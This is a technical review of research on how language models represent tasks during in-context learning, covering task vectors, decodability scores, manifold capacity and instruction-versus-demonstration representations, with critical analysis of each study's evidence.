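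The dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector. The researchers chose the layer using separate development data, and the best layer was near the middle of the network. They tested seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters on 18 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or making a noun plural. With the vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with real demonstrations. Without the vector or demonstrations, their accuracy was only 10–20%.

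The vector can override demonstrations. When the prompt demonstrated the past tense but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for the "-ing" form, LLaMA models gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two other pairs of conflicting tasks, the models performed the inserted task 77% and 78% of the time.

They also extracted 50 vectors per task, using different demonstrations and dummy queries. Vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks, forming separate clusters. But the tasks also used different kinds of text, such as single letters, French words and names of countries, and this difference alone could explain the separation.

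Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a vector from the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To choose the heads, they ran models on prompts with shuffled labels and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from correctly labelled prompts. They kept the heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, they summed the average outputs of ten.

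Adding this sum to GPT-J's hidden state raised accuracy from 39% to 91% on prompts with shuffled labels, and from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no demonstrations. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy without demonstrations rose from 8% to 84%. These figures cover only queries that the models could already answer with ten correct demonstrations, so they measure how much of that performance the sum restores.

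Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, looked for separate signs of inferring a task and carrying it out. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few recurring components called features. In Gemma-1 2B, "task-detection" features became active where a demonstration had just completed the task, while "task-execution" features became active mainly at the arrow just before an answer. Disabling the detection features also disabled the execution features, which supports the two-stage account, at least for simple tasks such as antonyms and translation.

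### Task clouds in a small transformer

Han and colleagues wanted to know how task vectors arise and why they work better for some tasks than for others. They first trained a 12-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial regression problems.

Each input was a list of 16 random numbers, divided by position into four fixed blocks of four. Within a prompt, every output was a weighted sum of the numbers in the same block, plus a little noise. The model had to infer the block, which plays the role of the task, and the weights from 20 examples. A model that has identified the block needs only about four examples to find the four weights, while one that can't identify it may need 16.

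Early in training, the hidden states for all four blocks formed a single cluster, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that allows for all 16 positions. Then one block's hidden states separated from the rest, the error on that block fell abruptly, and the model began to solve it as a problem with four unknowns. Later the hidden states for the other three blocks also separated, and the error on those blocks fell.

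To test whether later layers used this separation, the researchers replaced the hidden state at layer 5 with the average state for a chosen block. While three blocks still shared a cloud, swapping their averages with one another raised the error only slightly, but swapping averages between the two clouds raised it sharply. By the end of training, using the average from any wrong block raised the error.

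The intervention is good evidence that the model's answers depended on the position of its hidden state. It can't show that separation came first during training, because separation and accuracy improved together. Training also varied between runs, and in one of three repeat runs the error on all four blocks fell at the same time.

In another version of the experiment, eight tasks formed two groups, and the tasks within a group used overlapping positions. The model separated the groups but never fully separated the tasks within each group. The representations of related tasks may overlap because the model can use much of the same computation for them.

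### Measuring task decodability

Han and colleagues designed two families of six tasks each for pretrained language models. In word tagging, the word-finding task described earlier, the model finds the first noun, adjective, verb, adverb, preposition or pronoun in a sentence from the *Wall Street Journal*. In bitwise arithmetic, the model combines two five-digit binary numbers using AND, NAND, OR, NOR, XOR or XNOR. For example, 10110 and 00111 give 00110 under AND and 10001 under XOR. Each family also has a Null task, in which the answer is a random word or random digits.

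They defined task decodability as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts for each task and record the hidden state at the token just before the answer.
2. For each prompt, find the ten nearest hidden states among all the other prompts.
3. Let those ten vote on the task.
4. Count the share of prompts for which the vote is correct.

If six of a noun prompt's neighbours are noun prompts, three are pronoun prompts and one is a Null prompt, the vote is "noun" and the prompt counts as decoded. With seven classes, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The researchers computed the score at every layer and used the layer where it was highest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was layer 15 for tagging and layer 13 for arithmetic.

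The score depends on which tasks are compared, so Han and colleagues warn that it is meaningful only for sets of similar, easily confused tasks.

In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts for the noun, pronoun, AND and OR tasks formed distinct clusters once they held enough demonstrations. Adjective, preposition, XOR and XNOR prompts stayed mixed with the Null prompts. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy, while those mixed with Null tended to have low accuracy and gained less from extra demonstrations. The same trend appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, three Gemma-2 models and Mamba-2 8B, which has a different architecture. In saved versions of OLMo-7B from different stages of pretraining, average decodability and accuracy rose together.

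The trend is consistent, but its strength is hard to judge. Han and colleagues show it in scatter plots without giving correlation coefficients, and each family has only six real tasks. A correlation across six points must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. Results from more models on the same tasks are not fully independent evidence, because the models were trained on similar text and tended to do well on the same tasks. AND and OR are also more common in ordinary text than XNOR, and familiarity could improve both decodability and accuracy without one causing the other.

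Han and colleagues matched the inputs across tasks, but the proportion of 1s in the demonstrations' answers still differs between tasks. With random inputs, a quarter of the output digits are 1 under AND and NOR, three-quarters under OR and NAND, and half under XOR, XNOR and Null. The XOR and XNOR prompts may lie near the Null prompts partly because their answers have the same proportion of 1s.

A classifier that only counted ones could at best sort the prompts into those three groups and guess within each, which would identify 43% of them (½ for four of the tasks and ⅓ for the other three). Han and colleagues report an average decodability of 0.43 for arithmetic. The match may be a coincidence, but that score doesn't require the model to have worked out any operator.

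In arithmetic, missing information in the demonstrations rarely explains a model's failure on a task such as XOR. An operator is fully defined by its outputs for the digit pairs 0-0, 0-1, 1-0 and 1-1, and the single pair of numbers in the example above contains all four. Four random demonstrations leave out one of these pairs only about 1% of the time.

### What happens when researchers change the hidden states

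Han and colleagues next inserted average hidden states into the model. For well-separated tasks such as noun, verb, AND and OR, the average from prompts where the model had inferred the task correctly improved performance by up to about 14%, and the average from Null prompts reduced it by up to about 15%. For XOR, XNOR, adjective and preposition, the improvement was only about 2% and the reduction only about 6%.

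The researchers conclude that decodability reflects the quality of the task vector. The small gains on the overlapping tasks are consistent with this, but they don't show why the model failed. If the model could compute XOR and had only failed to recognise it as the task, a good XOR vector should have helped a great deal. Either the inserted average was a poor vector for XOR, or the model couldn't compute XOR even with a good one.

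A second set of experiments improved the model or the prompt and recorded what happened to both decodability and accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers on each family of tasks. Separately, they left the model alone and added the name of the operator or a direction such as "Find the first noun in the sentence" to the prompt. All results are averages with four demonstrations:

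| Change | Tagging: decodability | Tagging: accuracy | Arithmetic: decodability | Arithmetic: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Tune first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Tune last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
| Name the task in the prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Han and colleagues emphasise the second row, where decodability and accuracy rose together. They suggest that extra demonstrations, fine-tuning and prompting may all help because they improve task encoding. This is hard to accept as a general explanation, given the other rows.

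In tagging, naming the task in the prompt and tuning the first ten layers produced nearly the same decodability, but accuracy was twice as high with tuning as with naming the task. High decodability is therefore not enough for high accuracy. The failures that remained when the prompt named the task are the ones described earlier as likely execution failures.

The score of 0.97 may also overstate how well the model had inferred the task. Prompts that name different tasks contain different words, and the nearest neighbours could reflect that difference in wording. Han and colleagues raise this possibility because decodability in arithmetic was already high in the model's first few layers, before much computation had taken place.

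In arithmetic, tuning the last ten layers raised accuracy by 40 points while decodability stayed at 0.43. Decodability could hardly have changed, since the researchers measured it at layer 13 and tuned only later layers. But accuracy ended up well above decodability, so for at least about a quarter of the prompts, the tuned model must have answered correctly even though the neighbour vote at layer 13 gave the wrong operator.

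So high decodability in the middle of the network is not necessary either. The tuned layers may have separated the tasks themselves, or they may have used information at layer 13 that a vote among neighbours doesn't detect. Either way, a forecast based on layer 13 would have missed the improvement.

AND and XOR usually require different answers for the same two numbers, so a model that gets both right must have different final hidden states for the two tasks. That difference could still be small compared with the differences between hidden states for different pairs of numbers. The nearest neighbours would then group prompts by their numbers, even though the output matrix could produce the correct answer.

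The gain from tuning the first ten layers could have come from improvements in how the model finds adjectives as well as in how it recognises the adjective task, because changes in those layers affect every later layer. Comparing early with late tuning can't separate the two effects.

### Solving tasks without separate clouds

Han and colleagues give another possible exception. They trained a small transformer on a mixture of regression problems, and it learned the linear, sparse linear and "leaky ReLU" (a straight line bent at zero) types but failed on the quadratic type. According to the main text, hidden states for the different types overlapped heavily despite the model's good performance. Removing attention heads one at a time suggested that the three learned types relied on many of the same heads. They propose that one procedure could solve all three, so distinguishing them would help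 the model little.

This evidence is shaky because the paper's appendix gives a contradictory description of the same figure. In the appendix, the mixture consists of linear, polynomial and sinusoidal problems, and the clouds separate clearly.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide firmer support in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch on problems that included linear regression, then tried to extract task vectors. In a three-layer model, inserting the vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. The vector therefore carried information about the task, but the model did better with real examples. The clouds of task vectors for three test functions overlapped considerably, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread across layers.

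Yang and colleagues then added a training penalty that forced the model to form a strong task vector at a chosen place. The vector became much more effective, while ordinary performance with examples stayed about the same. Evidently, the normally trained model could already infer and solve the task without a strong vector in one place. But the penalty also made the model more robust in other tests, so a clear task vector may still be useful.

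### What a single vector cannot express

Task vectors also fail on some tasks that models can learn from demonstrations. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, suggest that an inserted vector acts like a single demonstration made from a weighted mixture of the real ones. They derived this for a simplified transformer with linear attention.

Suppose the task is to multiply an input vector x by an unknown matrix W, and the mixed demonstration pairs an input x_v with an output y_v. The simplified model then estimates W as y_v·x_vᵀ, up to a scaling factor, and its prediction is

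Ŵx = (x_v · x) y_v

The dot product in brackets is a number, so every prediction is a multiple of y_v and the matrix has rank one.

Such a matrix can't swap two general vectors. If W turns a into A and A back into a, both must lie along y_v, so A = c·a for some number c. Applying W twice must return a, so c² = 1. The only possible swaps are copying (A = a) and negation (A = −a).

Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B with tasks that run in both directions. Given "a → A, B → b, c → C", the model has to switch the case of the next letter:

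| Task | With ten demonstrations | With a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Upper case to lower case | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Switch the case, either way | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Copy the letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the case-switching task, the vector usually produced the right letter, but accuracy on upper versus lower case was close to chance. Copying worked, as the theory predicts. The theory doesn't strictly apply to Llama, whose attention is not linear. A simpler explanation may be that the query used to extract the vector is already in upper or lower case, so the hidden state may favour one direction.

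A task can be easy to decode from a model's hidden states even when their average is a poor substitute for the individual states. For example, prompts that demonstrate case-switching could form a cluster far from those of other tasks, so a prompt's nearest neighbours would correctly identify its task. Replacing each hidden state with the cluster's average could still remove the information that depends on the query.

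Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, examined what demonstrations add to each attention head. They showed that a head's output u always has the form

u = w·u′ + b

Here u′ is what the head would output if it did not attend to the demonstrations, b is what it retrieves from them, and w is the share of its attention left for the rest of the prompt. If 70% of the head's attention goes to the demonstrations, w is 0.3. A task vector only adds a term, like b, whereas demonstrations also shrink the input's contribution by the factor w.

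The researchers averaged w and b over a set of prompts and applied them to new inputs without demonstrations. They call the result a task operator. In Qwen3-8B, which scored zero on all three of these tasks with no help, the accuracies were:

| Task | Eight demonstrations | Vector of Hendel and colleagues | Vector of Todd and colleagues | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to upper case | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
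| Remove duplicates from a list | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |
| Reverse a list | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |

The operator's advantage comes partly from where it acts. Task vectors usually change one token, while the operator changes the tokens of the input, the fixed text around it and the answer as the model writes it. When Xiong and colleagues restricted the operator to the fixed text in the smaller Qwen3-4B, accuracy at reversing lists fell from 39% to 8%, while accuracy at changing a word to upper case stayed at 100%.

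Task decodability has the same limitation, because it uses the hidden state at only one token. That may be enough when the answer is one word. In a task with a longer answer, such as reversing a list, much of the relevant activity occurs at other tokens, so a low score might only mean that the researcher measured the wrong token.

### Vectors that work when the answer is unreadable

Task decodability concerns whether an observer can read the task. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, instead asked whether an observer can read the answer, and whether this is possible when a task vector works. The study covered 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

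Nadaf made each vector by subtracting the average hidden state on prompts without demonstrations from the average on prompts with them. He read the answer using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers as if they came from the last one. A combination counted as readable if the right answer was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. It counted as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy.

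| | Vector works | Vector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer readable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not readable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf found more cases where the vector worked but the answer was not readable than cases where the answer was readable but the vector failed. Nadaf had expected to find the second kind. For capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector gave 88% accuracy, but the answer was readable with the logit lens for at most 5.6% of countries.

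This is less paradoxical given that the logit lens was applied to prompts with no demonstrations and no inserted vector, so the model may not have worked out the answer at that point. Inserting the vector could then have started the computation, which would fit Todd and colleagues' view that such vectors trigger a procedure rather than contain its result.

In Llama and Gemma, the answer often stayed unreadable through the logit lens after Nadaf added the vector. For capital cities, the reading never rose above 7.8%. This result is harder to explain because the logit lens at the last layer is the same as the model's own prediction of the next token, so a correct answer ought to appear there. The scoring may account for much of the gap between accuracy and readability. An answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens covered only the first.

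Nadaf also trained a small nonlinear network, or probe, to read the answers. To check that the probe wasn't just relying on how often each answer appeared, he trained a second one on shuffled answers and required the first to do clearly better. The first probe recovered the answer in five of the ten unreadable cases.

The other five are weak evidence that the information was absent. Three involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight possible answers. Ten guesses can therefore include nearly all of them, and the probe trained on shuffled answers scored as well as the real one. The probe also missed information that was present. For plurals in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2, the logit lens found the answer 90% of the time and the probe never did. Each noun has its own plural, so the test answers were probably missing from the probe's training data.

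The study also tested whether a task vector transfers better between two prompt wordings when their vectors point in similar directions. For each task, Nadaf extracted vectors from eight differently worded prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "capital(France) =", and tried each vector on the other wordings. Task identity explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer accuracy, depending on the model. Vector similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points.

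## Instructions and demonstrations: manifold capacity compared with accuracy

Task decodability measures how well a model separates different tasks. To answer correctly, the model must also separate the possible answers within a single task. Kirsanov and colleagues measured this second kind of separation with manifold capacity and compared it with accuracy for several kinds of prompt. One kind was an instruction, which states the task in words and so leaves the model little to infer.

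### Sentences, prompts and models

The researchers needed sentences that a model could classify in several unrelated ways, so they had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. Each sentence has one of five sentiments, one of five topics and one of five intents. For example, "Tomorrow's blood test results might reveal something I'm not prepared to handle" expresses fear, concerns health and is meant literally. Claude had to convey each emotion without naming it. The final set had 500 sentences for building prompts and 500 for testing, with 100 test sentences in every category.

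| Prompt | What comes before the test sentence |
|---|---|
| Raw (the control) | Nothing |
| Instruction | A statement that the task is text classification, with the five category names |
| Demonstrations | 1 to 40 sentences with their categories |
| Soft prompt | 1 to 20 trained vectors in place of words |

Every prompt ended with the test sentence and the word "Category:". An answer counted as correct only if the first token of the right category had the highest score of any token in the model's vocabulary. Accuracy could fall below 20%, the level expected from guessing among five categories, because the model might answer with a word that wasn't a category.

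The main results come from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The researchers repeated the work with the base version of Gemma-2 2B, and checked the main single-task results on two public datasets, one of news articles and one of questions.

The researchers measured capacity at every layer, both at the tokens of the test sentence and at the last token of the prompt, by testing how easily a boundary could separate one category from the other four. Instructions and demonstrations come before the test sentence, so they can change how the model processes the sentence as well as how it prepares the answer.

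### Where each kind of prompt acts

At the sentence tokens, demonstrations raised the manifold capacity of the sentiment categories in the early and middle layers. Each category's cloud of points spread along fewer directions, and the arrangement of the clouds relative to one another improved. The instruction had little effect there.

At the last token, the instruction raised capacity above the raw control from around layer 8 to the final layer. Demonstrations raised it further, even when there were only a few.

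On average, the model answered more accurately with the instruction than with five or fewer demonstrations. Larger sets of demonstrations gave higher accuracy than the instruction, but accuracy soon levelled off as more were added. With only a few demonstrations, then, the model separated the sentiments better than it did with the instruction but answered less accurately.

Kirsanov and colleagues also changed the labels in the demonstrations. In one version they replaced each category name with a letter. In another they swapped the names consistently, so that joyful sentences might always be labeled "Anger".

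| Labels | Accuracy | Capacity at the sentence tokens | Capacity at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| True names | High after a few demonstrations | Raised | High |
| Letters | Needed more demonstrations | About the same as with true names | Much lower |
| Swapped names | Low | About the same as with true names | About the same as with true names |

The similar results at the sentence tokens suggest that the example sentences, rather than their pairing with labels, caused the change in the early and middle layers. This fits Min and colleagues' finding that replacing the inputs often hurt performance more than randomising the labels did.

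With letters, low capacity went with low accuracy, as it should if capacity predicts accuracy. With swapped names, capacity stayed high even though the model scored poorly, whether the researchers marked its answers against the swapped names or the original ones. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that the representation was intact but the readout failed.

However, capacity measures only how well a model sorts the sentences into groups, so it could not have revealed whether the model had learned which name the demonstrations gave each group, as the intended task required. If each name has exactly one replacement, the joyful sentences still form one group and the angry sentences another after the swap. A model that represented true sentiment and ignored the demonstrations' new rule would therefore have the same capacity as one that had learned the rule.

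### Equal capacity, unequal accuracy

The accuracy of a prompt with few demonstrations often depends on which examples it contains. To test whether geometry explains this, Kirsanov and colleagues fixed the number of demonstrations and repeatedly drew new examples at random. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 0.1 to about 0.6.

Capacity at the last token of the final layer hardly changed. Even the least accurate draws had significantly higher capacity than the instruction, and the five worst draws had nearly the same capacity as the five best at every layer. Choosing a prompt by capacity would therefore have favored five demonstrations that gave under 10% accuracy over a much more accurate instruction.

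Label imbalance can't explain the range, because the researchers covered the categories as evenly as possible. Five demonstrations included one example of each sentiment, and none of these prompts repeated a single label, as Liu's did. The draws could differ only in which sentences they used and their order.

Kirsanov and colleagues use a process of elimination to attribute the difference in accuracy between good and bad draws to the readout. Good separation makes high accuracy possible for a linear readout but does not guarantee it. If the clouds are equally separable in both kinds of draw, the difference must come from how they line up with the directions that the output matrix reads.

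A made-up case with two labels shows how this could happen. Suppose the model answers "Joy" when the two coordinates of its hidden state add up to more than zero, and "Sadness" otherwise. Only the second coordinate depends on the test sentence:

| Draw | Joyful sentences | Sad sentences | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | "Joy" and "Sadness" | 100% |
| Bad | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | "Joy" for both | 50% |

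The bad demonstrations shift every hidden state by the same amount. The clouds are as far apart as before and the same boundary divides them, but the model's own rule now puts both on the same side. The output matrix is the same in both draws, so only the position of the hidden states relative to it has changed.

But a bias towards one of the five sentiments would not be enough to explain the worst draws. The test set was balanced, so a model that always answered "Joy" would score 0.2. To score below 0.1, the model must have confused categories systematically or often answered with words that weren't on the list. For example, if it inferred that the task was "describe the mood", it might write "worried" when the correct label was "Fear", and it could score zero even if its clouds were well separated.

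The readout explanation doesn't rule out a failure to infer the intended task, because a model that misunderstood which kind of answer to give could also show high capacity and poor alignment. Researchers would need to look at the wrong answers to distinguish the two cases.

### Replacing the readout

Kirsanov and colleagues did not measure alignment directly, but suggested comparing the model's output with a separately trained classifier. *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* (2024) had already made such a comparison, keeping the model's final hidden states and replacing only the rule for turning them into answers.

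The new rule averaged the hidden states of 16 labelled prompts per class to find each class's centre, then gave each test prompt the label of the nearest centre. The experiments covered six models, from GPT2-XL to a 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, and ten classification datasets. The rule performed about 20% better than the strongest alternative method and up to about twice as well as ordinary prompting. This is good evidence that hidden states often contain class information that the usual readout does not use.

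Several of the alternatives are calibration methods, which adjust the probabilities that the model gives to the label words. In the made-up case above, subtracting 3 from every total would correct the bad draw. But no such adjustment can help if the classes do not differ along the direction that the output matrix uses. Using the class centres can change the direction as well.

The comparison doesn't show what went wrong in the model, because the new rule learned from labelled examples which label belongs to each cloud. The rule would also correct a model that wrote "worried" instead of "Fear". *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) measured alignment more directly and also found that demonstrations improved alignment rather than separability.

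Other measures of hidden states may still detect a bad set of demonstrations. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) trained a small network on the last-layer hidden states of LLaMA3-8B to predict whether a given query and set of demonstrations would succeed, and it separated successes from failures well. Unlike capacity, such a network can use the position of each hidden state. However, *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) found that one measure based on position, the size of the shift that demonstrations cause in a model's hidden states, does not predict whether the demonstrations will make its answers worse.

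### Demonstrations of a different task

Every sentence had three labels, so Kirsanov and colleagues could prompt the model for one task and measure how well it separated the sentences by their labels for another. For example, they could give demonstrations of sentiment and then group the test sentences by topic. Three tasks and three groupings gave nine combinations.

More demonstrations raised capacity at the sentence tokens in the middle layers for all three groupings, but raised it most for the demonstrated task. Having similar sentences in the context apparently helps the model represent their features, including those irrelevant to the current task.

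At the last token, the effect on the other tasks reversed partway through the network. In the earlier layers, adding sentiment demonstrations made topics easier to separate. In the later layers, each added demonstration made topics harder to separate but still made sentiments easier to separate. Kirsanov and colleagues suggest that the model discards irrelevant features as it prepares its answer.

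Within-class dimension, the number of directions in which each cloud spreads, fell both for the task in use and for the tasks the model was discarding, so dimension alone didn't show which task was gaining. The difference between the two cases came from how each cloud's directions of spread related to the position of its centre.

Comparing manifold capacity across tasks might be more informative than measuring it for one task. If topics separated better than sentiments in the late layers after sentiment demonstrations, the model might have inferred the wrong task. Kirsanov and colleagues did not test this on prompts where the model failed.

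### Soft prompts

A soft prompt consists of vectors that training adjusts directly, so they need not correspond to words. The researchers trained a separate soft prompt for each task. They placed it before each sentence and adjusted its vectors to make the correct category more likely, without changing the model's weights.

Soft prompts were consistently more accurate than demonstrations, and their length made no significant difference. But soft prompts left the earlier layers almost unchanged and didn't produce the rise around layer 12 that other prompts did. Most of their effect came in the later layers, where they reduced the separation of the other two tasks more than demonstrations did.

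With a soft prompt of five vectors, capacity at the last token was higher than with the instruction but lower than with 40 demonstrations, even though the soft prompt was the most accurate kind of prompt. This is unsurprising if alignment matters, because training optimized the soft prompt to produce the right output token, not to separate the clouds any further than that required.

### Task vectors from instructions

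Capacity shows how well a model separates answers, but not whether a stated task and an inferred task have the same internal representation. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, studied this by adapting the method of Todd and colleagues to extract task vectors from instructions:

1. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, read examples of each task and wrote many possible instructions, such as "Map country names to their capitals".
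2. For each model under study, the researchers kept the five instructions that gave the highest accuracy. They averaged the output of every attention head over prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. They chose and summed heads as Todd and colleagues had, but in place of shuffled labels they used prompts whose instruction was random tokens, unrelated text or an instruction for another task. They kept the 20 heads with the largest effects.

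The study covered 12 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 50 simple tasks, such as antonyms and translation. Inserting the vector into prompts with no instruction raised average accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. A single vector can therefore carry much of the information about a task, whether the task is stated in an instruction or inferred from examples.

The researchers ran the original method on demonstrations too, and compared the top 20 heads from each:

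| Model | Accuracy, ten demonstrations | Accuracy, five best instructions | Heads in both top 20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 75.3% | 71.1% | 7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 79.0% | 83.3% | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 82.1% | 76.7% | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 84.6% | 85.1% | 4 |

Instructions and demonstrations gave similar accuracy but used mostly different attention heads. The overlap was still much larger than expected by chance, since two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average. Davidson and colleagues therefore describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping.

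Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. But in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

Davidson and colleagues also report that heads chosen using instructions were more useful for building demonstration vectors than heads chosen using demonstrations were for building instruction vectors. They take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is more basic to these models, partly because instruction heads had larger effects in demonstration prompts than demonstration heads had in instruction prompts.

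That comparison is uneven because the top heads generally had larger effects in demonstration prompts. In demonstration prompts, the base Llama-3.2-3B's instruction heads had 21% of the effect of its demonstration heads. In instruction prompts, its demonstration heads had 50% of the effect of its instruction heads. Measured this way, the asymmetry reverses in all four models in the table.

### Evidence for a shared representation

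*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* found much more overlap by choosing heads differently. It applied the output matrix to each head's output and looked for words that described the task. For questions about capitals, some heads produced words such as "cities", whether the prompt contained an instruction or examples. Across 17 tasks in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 73% of these "lexical task heads" were common to both kinds of prompt.

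Inserting these heads' average activity into a prompt with no task information also raised accuracy, by similar amounts whether the activity came from instructions or from examples. The effect varied from about 10% to 90% of task performance, so for some tasks most of the representation must lie elsewhere. The test for a lexical task head is also lenient, requiring one descriptive word among the top ten in only a tenth of the prompts.

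How researchers selected heads probably explains part of the disagreement. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compared the heads that most affected the answer with those that represented a task in the same way across prompt formats, and found almost no overlap between the top 20 of each kind. Davidson and colleagues chose heads by their effect on the answer, so they were likely to find format-specific ones. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because lexical task heads affect answers too.

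Different heads may also contribute to similar hidden states. *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (Luo, Darrell and Bar, 2024) used the whole hidden state at one token as the task vector, as Hendel and colleagues had done. It tested models that accept both images and text on six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's young. The vectors clustered mainly by task, whether the examples were text or images.

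In Idefics2, the best of the three models Luo and colleagues tested, a vector from an instruction worked about as well on image queries as one from five text examples. The average of the two did 18% better than the one from examples. Luo and colleagues suggest that the instruction defines the task in general terms while the examples clarify the answer format. Averaging two imperfect estimates of the same vector could also help by cancelling some of the noise.

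Where researchers measure therefore matters when they look for a task representation that is independent of the prompt. A monitor that reads only the heads Davidson and colleagues found with demonstrations might miss the same task when a user states it in words. Reading the whole hidden state may work better. In Courellis's patients, too, some of the geometry was the same whether they discovered the rule or began to use it after an explanation.

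### Limits of the capacity experiments

Kirsanov and colleagues used only classification tasks with a fixed set of categories and scored the first token of each answer. Their results may not extend to open-ended tasks, which have no obvious label manifolds. They also used only base models, which puts instructions at a disadvantage. Davidson found that further training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 8.4 points with instructions but by only 2.5 with demonstrations.

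The wording of the instruction could also matter. Kirsanov and colleagues used one template, whereas Davidson and colleagues chose the best of many instructions for each task and model. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* found that accuracy on the same antonyms could differ fourfold between prompts. A different instruction might have changed the comparison with five demonstrations, though it wouldn't explain why capacity stayed flat across draws.

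Sentences written by a language model may vary less than ordinary text. The public datasets address this concern for the single-task results, but not for the cross-task comparisons, which needed three labels per sentence. Few other groups have tested the approach. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies manifold capacity to models as they reason and describes its use on language models as still at an early stage.

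These capacities describe label manifolds, not task clouds, which is their most important limit for predicting task inference. The researchers grouped hidden states by the intended answer, under a prompt they had already chosen. They did not measure whether good and bad sets of five demonstrations put the model's hidden states in different task clouds. Even if the model inferred a different task from the bad sets, the label manifolds could be equally separable within each cloud.

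## Examples that fit more than one task

A model can infer a task that fits every demonstration and still fail if the prompt's author meant a different one. Liu's eight animals, all labelled "cat", are an extreme case, but ordinary prompts can also fit more than one task. If every positive review in a prompt is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, the labels could stand for sentiment or for topic.

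In the two-stage account, reviews that fit both tasks equally well don't change the odds between them. If a model starts with a probability of 0.8 for sentiment and 0.2 for topic, it stays there however many such reviews it reads. Now suppose the author adds a positive review of a restaurant, with the label that restaurants have had so far. If this example has a likelihood of 0.1 under sentiment and 0.9 under topic, the probability of topic becomes

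(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

One informative example is enough to make topic the likelier task. A model with a stronger initial preference for sentiment would need three:

| Informative examples | Probability of topic, starting at 0.2 | Probability of topic, starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

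*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* tested models with two, four or eight demonstrations, drawn either from a pool that several rules could explain or from a pool that pointed more clearly to one rule. Accuracy was higher with the clearer pool on both tasks, in models of 30 and 235 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with the number of demonstrations.

### Which task GPT-3 preferred

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured these initial preferences in the original GPT-3 model, davinci, and in text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions. Each prompt held 16 examples labeled 0 or 1, and two features predicted the labels equally well. The researchers then tested the models on 1,200 inputs, such as positive restaurant reviews, for which the two features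 predicted different labels.

"Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations" tested two GPT-3 models, davinci and text-davinci-002, on examples that fit both a dataset's standard label and an alternative such as topic, length or punctuation. Both models generally strongly preferred sentiment to its alternatives, but neither clearly preferred toxicity to features such as the religion a comment mentioned. When the task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, or to answer a question about a passage, davinci tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 preferred the standard label. Two related models could therefore infer different tasks from the same demonstrations.

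Si and colleagues next tried to make the models use the alternative feature. The table gives the average share of answers that matched it:

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words that describe the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| An explanation in each example | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Informative examples in place of half the ambiguous ones | 65.5% | 51.6% |

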